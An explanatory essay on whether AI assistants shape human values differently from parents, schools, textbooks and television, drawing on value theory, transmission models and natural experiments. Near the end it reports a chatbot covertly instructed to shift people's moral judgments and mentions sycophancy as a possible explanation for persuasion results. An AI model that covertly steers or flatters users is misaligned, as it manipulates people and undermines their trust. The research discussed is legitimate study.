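# Does AI shape human values in a different way from ordinary culture?

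## How do people come by their values without AI?

Values are lasting priorities, such as loyalty or achievement, that guide a person's choices across many situations. People pick them up over years from parents, schools, religion, friends, art and the media, a process social scientists call cultural transmission. When AI plays no part, this process is ordinary cultural influence.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are conversational systems built on large language models, have recently joined the sources of people's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) notes that people increasingly turn to them when their values conflict over a decision. Some observers see assistants as one more influence among the many that have always shaped what people care about, while others think something new has begun. Both claims compare AI with ordinary culture,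 whose influence on values researchers have studied through surveys, formal models and a few natural experiments.

### Values, attitudes, beliefs and preferences

Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who is offered a better-paid job in another city, but whose partner would rather stay where they live now. Everyday speech doesn't separate this person's beliefs, preferences, attitudes and values. The person's belief is that the new job pays more, which is a claim about how things are. Wanting the new job more than the current one is a preference, a ranking of the available options. Disapproving of employers who expect staff to move is an attitude, a view on one particular issue. The value is broader, and concerns how much personal success matters to this person, in general, compared with the welfare of the people close to them. The same priority will come up again in decisions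 about Christmas shifts or the care of an ageing father. Seeing the rents in the other city could reverse the preference without changing the value.

In *Basic Human Values*, the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Attitudes and norms differ from values because they usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, and people do not rank them as they do their values. The distinction between values and beliefs is less clear, because Schwartz considers values a kind of belief, one that people cannot separate from emotion.

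People's values and attitudes are correlated. In 2002–3, more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey filled in a values scale and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that people who gave high priority to conformity and tradition tended to disagree, while those who gave high priority to universalism and hedonism tended to agree. But an argument, a new law or learning that a cousin is gay might change someone's opinion without changing how much they value tradition. So evidence that an influence has changed people's attitudes is not enough to show that it has changed their values.

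### Schwartz's circle and how a questionnaire scores it

Schwartz's theory names ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. In order, they are universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for the people one meets often), tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation (novelty and challenge) and self-direction (independent thought and action), which is next to universalism. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, achievement conflicts with benevolence because a person who pursues their own success will often have less to give to those who need help.

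Two axes summarize the pattern. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). The other runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism belongs to both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz cites evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People in those samples differ considerably in which values they rank highest, but the same values tend to conflict. Schwartz (2022) calls the conflicts between power and universalism, and between tradition and hedonism, near-universal. To check that the list was complete, researchers in 18 countries added items they thought it lacked, but no eleventh value emerged. Schwartz has since divided the ten values into nineteen narrower ones on the same circle.

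How people rank their values matters more than how highly they rate any one of them. In a laboratory game that Schwartz ran in Israel, valuing benevolence predicted cooperation only among people who rated power low. Ninety participants each chose how to divide money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group, and cooperating meant giving up a little so that the other person received the maximum. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In every other combination, including people who rated both values high, 35% to 43% did.

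Asking people to rate abstract nouns works badly with children and with adults who have had little schooling, so Schwartz devised the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. The standard version has forty short descriptions of a person, such as somebody who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents say how much they resemble each person, on six steps from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The questionnaire never mentions values. The score for each value is the average over its portraits. If the answers are scored from 6 down to 1, a respondent who answers 3, 2 and 1 to the three power portraits scores 2 for power. Schwartz then corrects for people who mark every portrait high or every portrait low, because he wants to measure the order of a person's priorities. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 items, and the revised PVQ, which covers all nineteen values,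 has 57. All of these versions rely on what people report about themselves.

In 20 European countries, older respondents gave more weight to tradition (a correlation of 0.33 with age) and less to stimulation (−0.37). Respondents with more years of education gave more weight to self-direction (0.19) and less to tradition (−0.22). Schwartz explains much of this by adaptation, in which people come to care more about values their circumstances let them pursue and less about values their circumstances block. For example, a job with freedom of choice makes self-direction matter more. Power and security are exceptions, because hardship makes people want them more. He also lists parenting, temperament, friends, the wider culture and the political and economic system as probable causes.

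None of these correlations shows which way the causation runs. Older people may hold different values because they have aged, or because they grew up in a different and often poorer world. People who value self-direction stay in education longer, as Schwartz points out, and they also choose friends, partners and jobs that suit their values. It seems clear from the research that Rahman and colleagues review that a person's overall ranking of values generally shifts over years, though the values foremost in their mind can vary from one decision to the next.

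### Three routes and a formula

Parents pass values to their children (vertical transmission), other adults and institutions pass them to the young (oblique transmission), and friends pass them to one another (horizontal transmission). Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman pioneered the mathematics of cultural transmission in evolutionary biology in 1981. About twenty years later, the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier brought the subject into economics. The main distinction there, as they explain in *Cultural Transmission* (2018), is between what parents do deliberately within the family and the copying and learning that happen outside it.

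Their basic model, which Bisin and Verdier (2001) set out in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, is deliberately bare. The population has two possible traits, and each family has one parent and one child. A trait can be any lasting feature of what somebody wants, from patience to religious commitment, so the economists' "preference" is wider than the choice between two jobs and takes in values. The child meets the parent's trait first and adopts it with probability d. If that fails, the child copies a role model picked at random from the whole population. A share q of the population has the parent's trait, so the chance that the child ends up like the parent is

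d + (1 − d)q.

Suppose that parents who hold a minority religion pass it on directly in 40% of cases (d = 0.4), and that 20% of the population shares their faith (q = 0.2). Their child then takes on the faith with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. If parents had no influence, the probability would be 0.2. A child from the other 80%, whose parents are equally good at passing on their own outlook, joins the minority with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

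As long as both groups of parents are equally successful at passing on their trait, the minority stays at 20%. If one group has a constant advantage, its trait spreads until nobody holds the other. That prediction fits the world poorly, since small religious and ethnic communities often last for centuries. Bisin and Verdier explain this by proposing that parents decide how hard to try. They assume that parents love their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own standards, which they call "imperfect empathy", so parents want their children to turn out like them. Effort at home makes a difference only when the outside world would otherwise have pulled the child the other way. Minority parents therefore have more reason to make the effort than majority parents, who can leave much of the work to the neighbours.

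Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give a simple version in which d = (1 − q) × V. Here d is how hard parents try to pass on their trait, q is the share of the population that already has it, and V is how much parents would mind if their child turned out differently. Suppose V is 0.5 for everyone and the minority is 20% of the population. Then d is 0.4 for minority parents and 0.1 for majority parents, and the minority grows to about 25% in one generation. It stops growing at one half, where both groups try equally hard. If parents in one group mind more, that group ends up with the larger share, but the smaller group survives.

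This result depends on the assumptions. Bisin and Verdier also describe models in which a child's trait is a blend of the parent's and society's average, and in the simplest of these everyone converges on the same point. In another version, taken from Wu and Zhang, people with extreme political views object far more strongly to the opposite extreme than to the centre, so they put more effort into shaping their children's views than moderates do, and the moderates die out. The formula is best used to separate what the home contributes from what the outside world contributes. The size of each contribution has to come from evidence.

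The model assumes that the outside role model is drawn at random, so a child meets traits in the proportions in which they exist in society. A government that writes the textbooks can bias the draw. If schooling made the outside influence favour the minority faith 80% of the time instead of 20%, a child of majority parents with d = 0.4 would adopt it with probability 0.48, up from 0.12. Slightly more than half of such children would still adopt their parents' faith.

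### What schools and television have changed

It is hard to establish whether schools and television have such effects, because families who choose a certain school or programme differ from other families. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which chance differences in date or address determine who is exposed to an influence.

Chinese provinces introduced new high-school textbooks at different times between 2004 and 2010, so students in the same province who started high school a year apart could study entirely different books. The Ministry of Education had openly stated its purpose, which was to form "a correct value system" in students. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. It compared the change in opinion between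 adjacent year groups in provinces where the books had changed between those years with the change between the same year groups in provinces where they had not. This removes fixed differences between provinces and any nationwide drift in opinion.

The new politics books moved students' views of government, democracy and markets by about 10–20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. On a five-point scale of trust in local government, for example, the share who chose 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the percentage of students who adopted the official view because of the new books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all questions was 8%. For more than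 a quarter of the questions, the rate was above 20%, which is high compared with the 3–8% that earlier researchers had estimated for Fox News.

Other aims failed. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity showed no statistically significant change, and their support for environmental protection moved, if anything, away from what the government wanted. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but their political activity was much the same.

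Some evidence suggests that the students had not merely learned what to say. Cantoni and colleagues asked for opinions in forms unlike exam questions, and trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise along with trust in officials, which makes a general habit of agreeable answers unlikely. The sample is less convincing. Only 18.6% of the students who received the invitation replied, and Peking University admits the country's best exam-takers, who absorb textbooks unusually well but also have a reputation for liberal views. Those two traits would bias the estimate in opposite directions.

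Nazi schools taught racial hatred across the whole curriculum, and membership of the Hitler Youth was compulsory. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the regime fell. The surveys covered some 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. The paper counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews. Of respondents born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met that definition. Those born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after adjusting for education and other personal characteristics.

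Anti-Semitism varied by place as well as by age. In districts where anti-Semitic parties had done best before 1914, nearly 8% of respondents were committed anti-Semites, against a little over 2% where those parties had done worst. The regime's teaching also had the greatest effect where local prejudice was already strong. An earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), gives evidence that parents also passed these attitudes on to their children (the vertical route).

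The German study has a weaker design than the Chinese one. Every German child of those years lived under the regime, so the study has to compare people by birth year, and those groups also differed in their experience of war and defeat. Voigtländer and Voth credit schooling over radio and cinema largely by elimination, because media exposure and the strength of the local party organisation explained little of the regional pattern. Their finding that the difference between birth years lasted into old age is harder to explain away.

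Television in Brazil seems to have influenced how many children women had, without any formal teaching. Soap operas there portrayed families much smaller than real ones, and one network, Rede Globo, had an effective monopoly on making them. Its signal reached different areas in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) used census data for 1970–1991 and found that women in areas with the signal had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later. Television also brings news and advertisements, which might explain the effect instead. But the 2012 version of the paper, published under the same title, cites the names parents gave their children and the content of the programmes as signs that the stories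 themselves mattered.

None of the three studies measured values in Schwartz's sense. The Chinese and German surveys recorded attitudes, although the German attitudes lasted most of a lifetime, so attitudes are not necessarily shallow. The Brazilian study recorded behaviour. A woman may have fewer children because she now cares more about independence, or because she has learned that a small family is possible and respectable, without any change in what she cares about. Experiments that deliberately try to change values give more direct evidence. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments, in which reported priorities moved by small to medium amounts, and a half-hour session that still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Evidence on the lasting effect of schools and the media on how people rank their values is mostly correlational.

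### How the channels compare

Parents, schools, friends and television all influence people at the same time. In Bisin and Verdier's formula, a person's values depend on both the home and the outside world. Even the Nazi state, which controlled the schools, the youth movement and the press, got different results in different towns, depending on what the adults there already thought. People also shape their own values, increasingly with age, because they choose friends, work and places to live partly by the values they already have.

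In ordinary culture, people get their values both from many small sources and from single sources that reach millions. A child has one or two parents, a few dozen teachers and any number of friends, while one politics textbook served a whole year group in a Chinese province and one network made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas. But those audiences also had parents, neighbours and classmates whom neither the ministry nor the network had picked.

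The speed of change differs just as much. Local anti-Semitism in Germany passed from generation to generation through two world wars and several changes of government. The Chinese ministry could change what an entire year group read from one September to the next, and attitudes differed from the first group to use the new books onward. But those students used the books for three years, and the Brazilian findings cover two decades of census data. These studies measured the effects of long exposure, so they give little idea of what a week or a month would do.

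People have the most room to answer back at home and among friends. A daughter can argue with her father, who knows her well enough to choose reasons that suit her and may change his own mind. A textbook or a soap opera is the same for everyone, and someone who objects can only disbelieve it or stop reading or watching. Disbelief protects people less than one might hope. The Chinese students knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it put in their textbooks, and they could find other views online. Cantoni and colleagues still found that the textbooks affected their views, and the effect did not differ significantly between students who followed foreign media and those who did not.

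The last difference is whether the influence is deliberate, which is independent of the other differences. Parents in the economic model try to shape their children's values, as the Chinese and Nazi authorities tried to shape their pupils' values. Friends mostly don't try to, and a scriptwriter may only want to tell a good story, but people pick things up from both. Deliberate efforts can also fail. Chinese officials wanted students to become more concerned about the environment, but those who read the new books were, if anything, slightly less concerned.

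## Why might AI influence on values be nothing new?

Parents, churches and ministries of education shaped people's values long before AI assistants existed. According to the continuity view, AI's influence on values is of the same kind. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks an assistant whether she should give up competitive swimming to help look after her younger brother. The assistant tells her that families depend on loyalty, gives an example and praises her for caring. Her grandmother might have said much the same. Anyone who objects to the assistant's answer but not to the grandmother's needs to explain the difference.

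### The argument in four premises

1. Everybody's values owe something to other people.
2. People accept most of this influence, and do not think less of a value because a parent or teacher passed it on.
3. AI influences values by the same means as people do: words, examples, praise and the choice of what to show.
4. If two influences work by the same means, every objection to one of them is also an objection to the other.

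The conclusion is that AI influence on values raises no objection that ordinary culture doesn't also raise. It follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 make it reassuring, because if ordinary influence is mostly acceptable and AI adds no new objection, AI influence should be mostly acceptable too. People who make this argument in conversation tend to leave premise 4 unstated, although much of the disagreement is about that premise.

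Premise 1 is hard to deny. In Bisin and Verdier's model, a child gets a trait from a parent or from somebody else, and the formula has no term for a value the child invents alone. People choose among influences and argue with them, but they use standards they learned earlier. A similar argument applies to preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* (2008) made the case for steering people towards better choices, judge a choice by what the person would prefer without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that behavioural economists have found that people have no stable preferences of this kind. If he is right, removing outside influence would not reveal what someone "really" prefers. Values are steadier than preferences, so his point applies to them only in part.

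The word "most" in premise 2 matters because cults and propaganda are ordinary culture too. A cult leader who praises recruits for obedience and hides their families' letters is using words, praise and the choice of what to show, as a good teacher does. So an influence can work entirely by familiar means and still be condemned by almost everybody. This is consistent with the continuity view, since people objected to cults long before AI, but it means that the view isn't reassuring. If assistants influenced their users in the way cults do, that influence would be very worrying even though it wasn't new.

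### Three senses of "different in kind"

Some people who reject the continuity view mean that AI has a new mechanism, a way of changing values that ordinary culture lacks. A pill that made people more generous would be such a mechanism, because it would bypass words and examples. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) makes a claim of this sort about AI. It calls AI agents a "qualitatively new coordinating substrate", roughly a new medium through which people come to think and act in step, and predicts that they will change how culture evolves in unprecedented ways. This forecast concerns culture as a whole and is not based on measurements of anybody's values.

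Others mean that the influence has a new moral status. It works as it always did, but there is now a reason to object to it (or to welcome it) that did not apply before. For example, a doctor who recommends a drug because the manufacturer pays her may use the same words as a doctor who recommends it because it works best, and their patients may recover equally well, but patients would still object to the payment.

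A threshold is a point past which more of the same has new effects. For example, extra cars make little difference to a road until the traffic stops moving. Of the three senses, this is the easiest to assert without evidence, because it requires only a large enough quantity, with no new mechanism and no new wrong. A threshold argument succeeded in American law on police surveillance, but a later case shows how hard it is to say where the threshold lies.

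The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to carry one out. Watching a car on a public road is not a search, and in 1983 the Supreme Court decided that using a radio beeper to help keep the car in view did not make it one. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) considered a case in which investigators of a series of robberies had obtained location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, or about 101 a day, according to the opinion as reproduced by FindLaw. The government's lawyers made what amounted to a continuity argument, saying that phone companies keep business records just as banks do and that this was a routine request for information from a witness.

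The Court disagreed by five votes to four, calling location records a "qualitatively different category" from bank records and lists of dialled numbers. Much of its reasoning concerned cost. Police had always been able to follow a suspect briefly, but following anyone for months was so difficult and expensive that they rarely tried, so people could expect not to be tracked for that long. Phone records gave the police up to five years of a person's movements at almost no expense. The records also covered every phone in the country, so officers could look back at the movements of someone they had only just begun to suspect. The Court said that phone companies, unlike a nosy neighbour who might have noticed many of the same comings and goings, track people constantly and keep a nearly complete record.

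The U.S. Supreme Court had held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, but left open whether a shorter period might be exempt. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) largely settled that question. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained about two hours of data from Google, which had logged the suspect's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The government argued that two hours reveals little about a person's life, and Justice Alito, dissenting, also thought the period too short. The majority answered that the Fourth Amendment had never applied only when an intrusion "goes too far". They also questioned how a time limit would work in practice, since under a six-hour limit an officer might request a whole morning's data and then make a second request for the afternoon. The amount of data the police took troubled them less than the ability to choose any two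 hours from a record of all a person's movements.

The claim that AI influence has crossed a threshold could mean that each person receives more influence, or that a provider, the company that trains and runs an assistant, could exert more if it chose to. These claims need different evidence. The analogy with *Carpenter* is limited, since the judges were interpreting a right against the government, not measuring effects on anybody. But the reasoning in the case makes the threshold claim testable. Someone making the claim would need to name a limit that protected people only because exceeding it was expensive, then show that AI has made exceeding it cheap.

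### A technology like print and bureaucracy

The continuity view has serious academic support, including from people who study culture. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that today's large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to picture them as intelligent agents. Like print, the models give people access to what others have written. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model is similarly a simplified summary of a body of text and images too large for anyone to grasp. Users can also ask the model to rearrange what it summarizes. On this account, someone who asks an assistant for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

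This is good support for premise 3, but Farrell and colleagues do not think it makes AI harmless. They write that seeing models as cultural technologies should raise estimates of their possible impact, since print played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They call earlier worries about misinformation, cultural homogenization and shifts in power "justified". Societies eventually tempered the effects of print with editors, peer review and libel laws, but only because people worked hard for them.

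A technology can be of an old kind and still bring something new. Print is a form of writing, as handwriting is, but it let one author reach thousands of readers. Similarly, the term "cultural technology" describes what a large model is and leaves open how it affects the people who use it, so it is compatible with the claim that AI will bring new dynamics into culture. Guilbeault and colleagues cite the 2025 paper in support of that claim, and James Evans is a co-author of both papers.

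A more direct challenge to the comparison is that books and markets only pass on what people put into them, whereas AI may add something new. Farrell and colleagues themselves say that people create new values, while cultural technologies transmit and organize them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI systems now generate culture as well as transmitting it and selecting what survives. One of their examples is the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol was highly unconventional by human standards. But AlphaGo could test its moves by playing against itself, with a clear measure of winning. No such measure exists for ways of living, and AI assistants learn largely from human writing. The example shows that a machine can produce something no person taught it, but not that assistants do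 this with values.

### Something has to go at the front of the counter

A cafeteria has to put some dish first on the counter, and the order of the dishes affects what people take. Thaler and Sunstein used examples like this to defend nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. They argued that since no arrangement is neutral, the manager may as well choose one that is good for the customers.

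Defenders of continuity can say the same about assistants. Any answer to the swimmer has to mention one consideration first. An assistant that refused to discuss the matter, or gave loyalty and ambition equal space, would also suggest how she ought to treat the choice. No provider can build an assistant that has no effect on its users' values, so having some effect can't be an objection to it.

*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen, 2022) describes the critics' reply that influence may be unavoidable but deliberate influence is not. It quotes Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), who compare choices that somebody has shaped on purpose with choices that people's own errors affect just as badly. They hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". A manager who arranged the dishes at random would influence what people ate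 for lunch just as much, but would not be imposing anything on anyone.

Hausman and Welch also care about how an influence works. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their comparison between a driver who wears a seat belt only because the law demands it and a person who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver dislikes the options but still chooses between them, whereas the other person's judgement plays no such part in his brushing. Hausman and Welch therefore find shaping people's choices for their own good "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces people's control over their own evaluations.

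This is a good reply to the unavoidability argument, but it does not separate AI from ordinary culture. Parents shape their children's values on purpose, and so did the Chinese officials who ordered new politics textbooks. If deliberate influence needs a justification that accidental influence does not, it needs one no matter who exerts it. The better lesson is that the unavoidability of some influence never justifies any particular influence, just as having to put some food at the front of a cafeteria counter does not justify putting the cake there.

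The nudge debate is also about choices rather than values. Someone who takes an apple in a cafeteria because it was nearest doesn't care more about health as a result. Even if every such nudge were acceptable, that would not settle whether lasting changes in what people care about are acceptable too.

### What education may do, other means may do

Philosophers have had a related argument about enhancement, the use of drugs, implants or genetic changes to improve people's abilities or character. John Harris, in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), points out that schools try to make children more intelligent and capable, and that nobody objects to this goal. He sees no reason not to pursue it by other means if they are safe. Neil Levy, in *Neuroethics* (2007), defends a parity principle, under which changing someone's brain and changing the surroundings they think with are morally equivalent, other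 things being equal.

By this argument, if it is acceptable to shape people's values through education, it is also acceptable to do so by other means. An AI assistant may therefore encourage honesty if a teacher may. Influence from AI seems even easier to justify than influence from a drug, because an assistant gives its users reasons and examples, as a teacher does.

Jürgen Habermas made the best-known objection to treating genetic changes like education. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that children can later dispute what their parents taught them but cannot argue with a gene their parents chose. This objection hardly applies to AI assistants, because people can argue with them and come to reject what they said. By Habermas's test, talking to an assistant is closer to upbringing than to genetic design. This supports the view that AI influence is continuous with ordinary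 culture, at least for as long as people remain able to question and reject what assistants tell them.

The parity argument is weakest in its condition that other things be equal. Schools influence children's values through words, but people accept that influence partly because it has limits. Parents can find out roughly what goes on in lessons, a head teacher can dismiss somebody who preaches, lessons end in the afternoon, and teachers may disagree with one another about nearly everything. Parity gives a reason to accept assistants if they work under similar conditions, but without those conditions they lack some of what made schooling acceptable.

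Parity also applies in reverse. If people decided that an assistant should not flatter its users into sharing a value, they would have to fault a teacher equally for doing the same to pupils. The principle means only that AI and ordinary culture should be treated consistently. Whether that treatment should be permissive depends on what makes any change of values legitimate, whatever its cause.

### Earlier alarms about new media

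In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared many children's habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The number of radio sets in the United States had grown from about 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. The director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio was worse than every earlier medium because no lock could keep it out of the home.

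Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, places Preston in a long line of alarms. Philosophers in ancient Greece worried about writing, and eighteenth-century critics worried about novels. Later alarms concerned comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben remarks that many of today's parents would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. She also observes that each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than people notice at first. Those who hold the continuity view conclude that people have repeatedly mistaken familiar things for unprecedented ones and are probably doing so again with AI.

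Some of the history supports this. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for contributing to children's maladjustment, and his book helped bring about restrictive laws. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people have since blamed it on video games and song lyrics. Critics and politicians also kept worrying that television caused aggression, even after careful studies had found little evidence that it did.

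However, an alarm can fade even if it was right. In Orben's account, public attention moved on from radio, comics and television before research had settled the worries about them, and researchers started again with the same questions about the next technology. Most of the alarms she describes were also about children's health, addiction and aggression, so disproving them would not show that the media had left values unchanged. Soap operas apparently did affect how many children Brazilian women had.

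Alarms about values are also hard to judge in hindsight, because a medium that changes what people care about also changes the standard by which later generations decide whether anything went wrong. A critic in 1935 might have feared that radio would make families care less about religious duty and more about entertainment. If she was right, her great-grandchildren might find the fear quaint because they have the values she was afraid of. Their amusement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that nothing went wrong.

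Waiting for proof is still risky, even if past alarms were false. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are visible, other technologies and institutions have adapted to it, which makes control difficult, expensive and slow.

### How hard are people to persuade?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a different reason for calm in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are much less gullible than others think they are. They compare what they hear with what they already think, weigh the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. He calls this "open vigilance" and thinks it evolved because communication could not have lasted without it. If listeners had believed everything, speakers would have exploited them until it was no longer worth listening. Mercier concludes that propaganda,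 political campaigns and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and work best when they tell people what they already believe. Nazi schooling fits this fairly well, since it had the greatest effect where local prejudice was already strong.

If he is right, people check what an AI assistant says before they believe it, as they do with any other speaker. Like preachers and advertisers, an assistant would have trouble persuading an ambitious person to put loyalty first.

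But "hard to persuade" is a matter of degree. The Chinese textbooks' median persuasion rate of 8% is far from everyone, but across a whole country it is still millions of people.

Mercier's account may also apply less well to assistants than to posters and broadcasts. Vigilance depends on what a listener knows about the speaker. Someone who has had a hundred useful answers about recipes and tax returns has good reason to think the assistant is competent, but may not know what its provider wants. Mercier also holds that arguments work best in conversation, where the listener can raise an objection and get an answer, as they can with an assistant but not with a textbook. His theory explains why broadcasts persuade so few people, but it also suggests that a patient conversational partner with good arguments might persuade more.

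His evidence is mostly about whether people believe what others tell them, but people often pick up values by example. A girl whose aunt is a nurse may grow up caring about service without hearing an argument for it, and a habit of checking claims would not have stopped her aunt's example from influencing her.

### Where the four replies attack the argument

Critics of the continuity view usually point to one of four features of AI: its scale, personalization, optimization, or concentration in a few providers.

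An appeal to scale doesn't challenge premise 3, because a million conversations like the swimmer's use the same means as one. It challenges premise 4, and for that the critic needs a threshold. Han and colleagues describe research in which adding a small fraction of very simple bots to a group of people changed how well the whole group coordinated, so the effect of artificial participants need not be proportional to their number. But those studies were about coordination rather than values, and textbooks and television networks have long reached millions of people.

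The most natural objection to premise 3 is personalization, meaning that an assistant fits what it says to what it has on record about the individual user. No book does this, but parents and priests do, and they often know the person far better. The critic therefore has to argue that the combination of personalization and scale is new. An assistant might give something like a priest's attention to millions of people, whereas a priest knows only a few hundred parishioners and a broadcaster reaches millions of strangers.

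Optimization is the repeated adjustment of a system so that it scores higher on a measured goal. For example, developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to produce more of what they rated highly. Han and colleagues suggest studying this as a form of cultural selection that acts on AI. A critic could use optimization against premise 3 by arguing that an unfamiliar process selects the familiar words. Or the critic could accept premise 3 and object to the goal, as patients object to the doctor's payment. That objection would be about moral status and would challenge premise 4. Hausman and Welch's complaint fits this case awkwardly, because optimization might push users' values in a direction that nobody at the provider chose or even noticed, so the influence would not express anybody's will.

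Concentration, the dependence of many people on a few providers, casts doubt on premise 2 as well as premise 4. People may accept a parent's influence partly because teachers and friends will influence the child in other ways, and that reason weakens if those other influences come from one company. Han and colleagues note that existing models typically treat artificial agents as independent of one another, although agents with the same owner may act in coordination. Schmidt describes a similar objection to government nudging in *The Power to Nudge*. Because nudges are inconspicuous, citizens have trouble keeping them under democratic control, and a government that relies on them gains unchecked power over people. This objection would apply even if every nudge did people good. Defenders of continuity can reply that one network made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas and that medieval bishops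 faced little competition. Both examples show that concentration is old, but few people today would choose either as a model of how a society should acquire its values.

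## Can AI change what people value, or only their opinions?

The continuity view rests on the assumption that AI influences people's values, and concerns only whether it does so in a new way. But the swimmer who talked with an assistant about loyalty may have changed her mind about only one decision. Experiments published in 2026 found that a conversation with an assistant can change people's opinions, and that its effect on how they judge moral dilemmas can last at least two weeks. People's priorities among values, in Schwartz's sense, also shifted, but the shift had faded by the end of the next task. None of these experiments followed anyone for much longer than two weeks, so they don't show whether AI changes what people care about in the long run.

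### Opinions about policies and about behaviour

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals, talk with one of six AI models and then rate the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The 65 proposals concerned taxes, benefits, voting rules, climate policy and chatbot behaviour. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals they had rated, for about ten minutes on average, while the rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, counting moves in either direction. Some of that movement is the normal variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice.

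Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls to judge whether the changes were welcome. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this polling method in the 1980s. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. Four American polls between 2019 and 2023 had used the same 65 proposals. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the AI conversations too. The group that talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the discussion of the proposals seems to have caused it. However, the match is between average shifts, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that a model may change minds in quite a different way from a group of citizens.

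The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the gap was practically unchanged after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, might be responsible, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that deliberative polls, unlike conversations with an assistant, bring people together with fellow citizens who disagree with them.

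All of these results concern attitudes. A judgment about whether one act is immoral is also an attitude, though it sounds closer to a value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one, a judge takes on a case although he is friends with the defendant. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the researchers had secretly instructed it to try to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. For the other four, it made small talk, for instance about cats and dogs.

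When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot argued for strictness with only 26 of the 47 people who completed the follow-up. For them, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after small talk. The later ratings did not differ significantly from those people gave right after the conversation, although the paper describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks.

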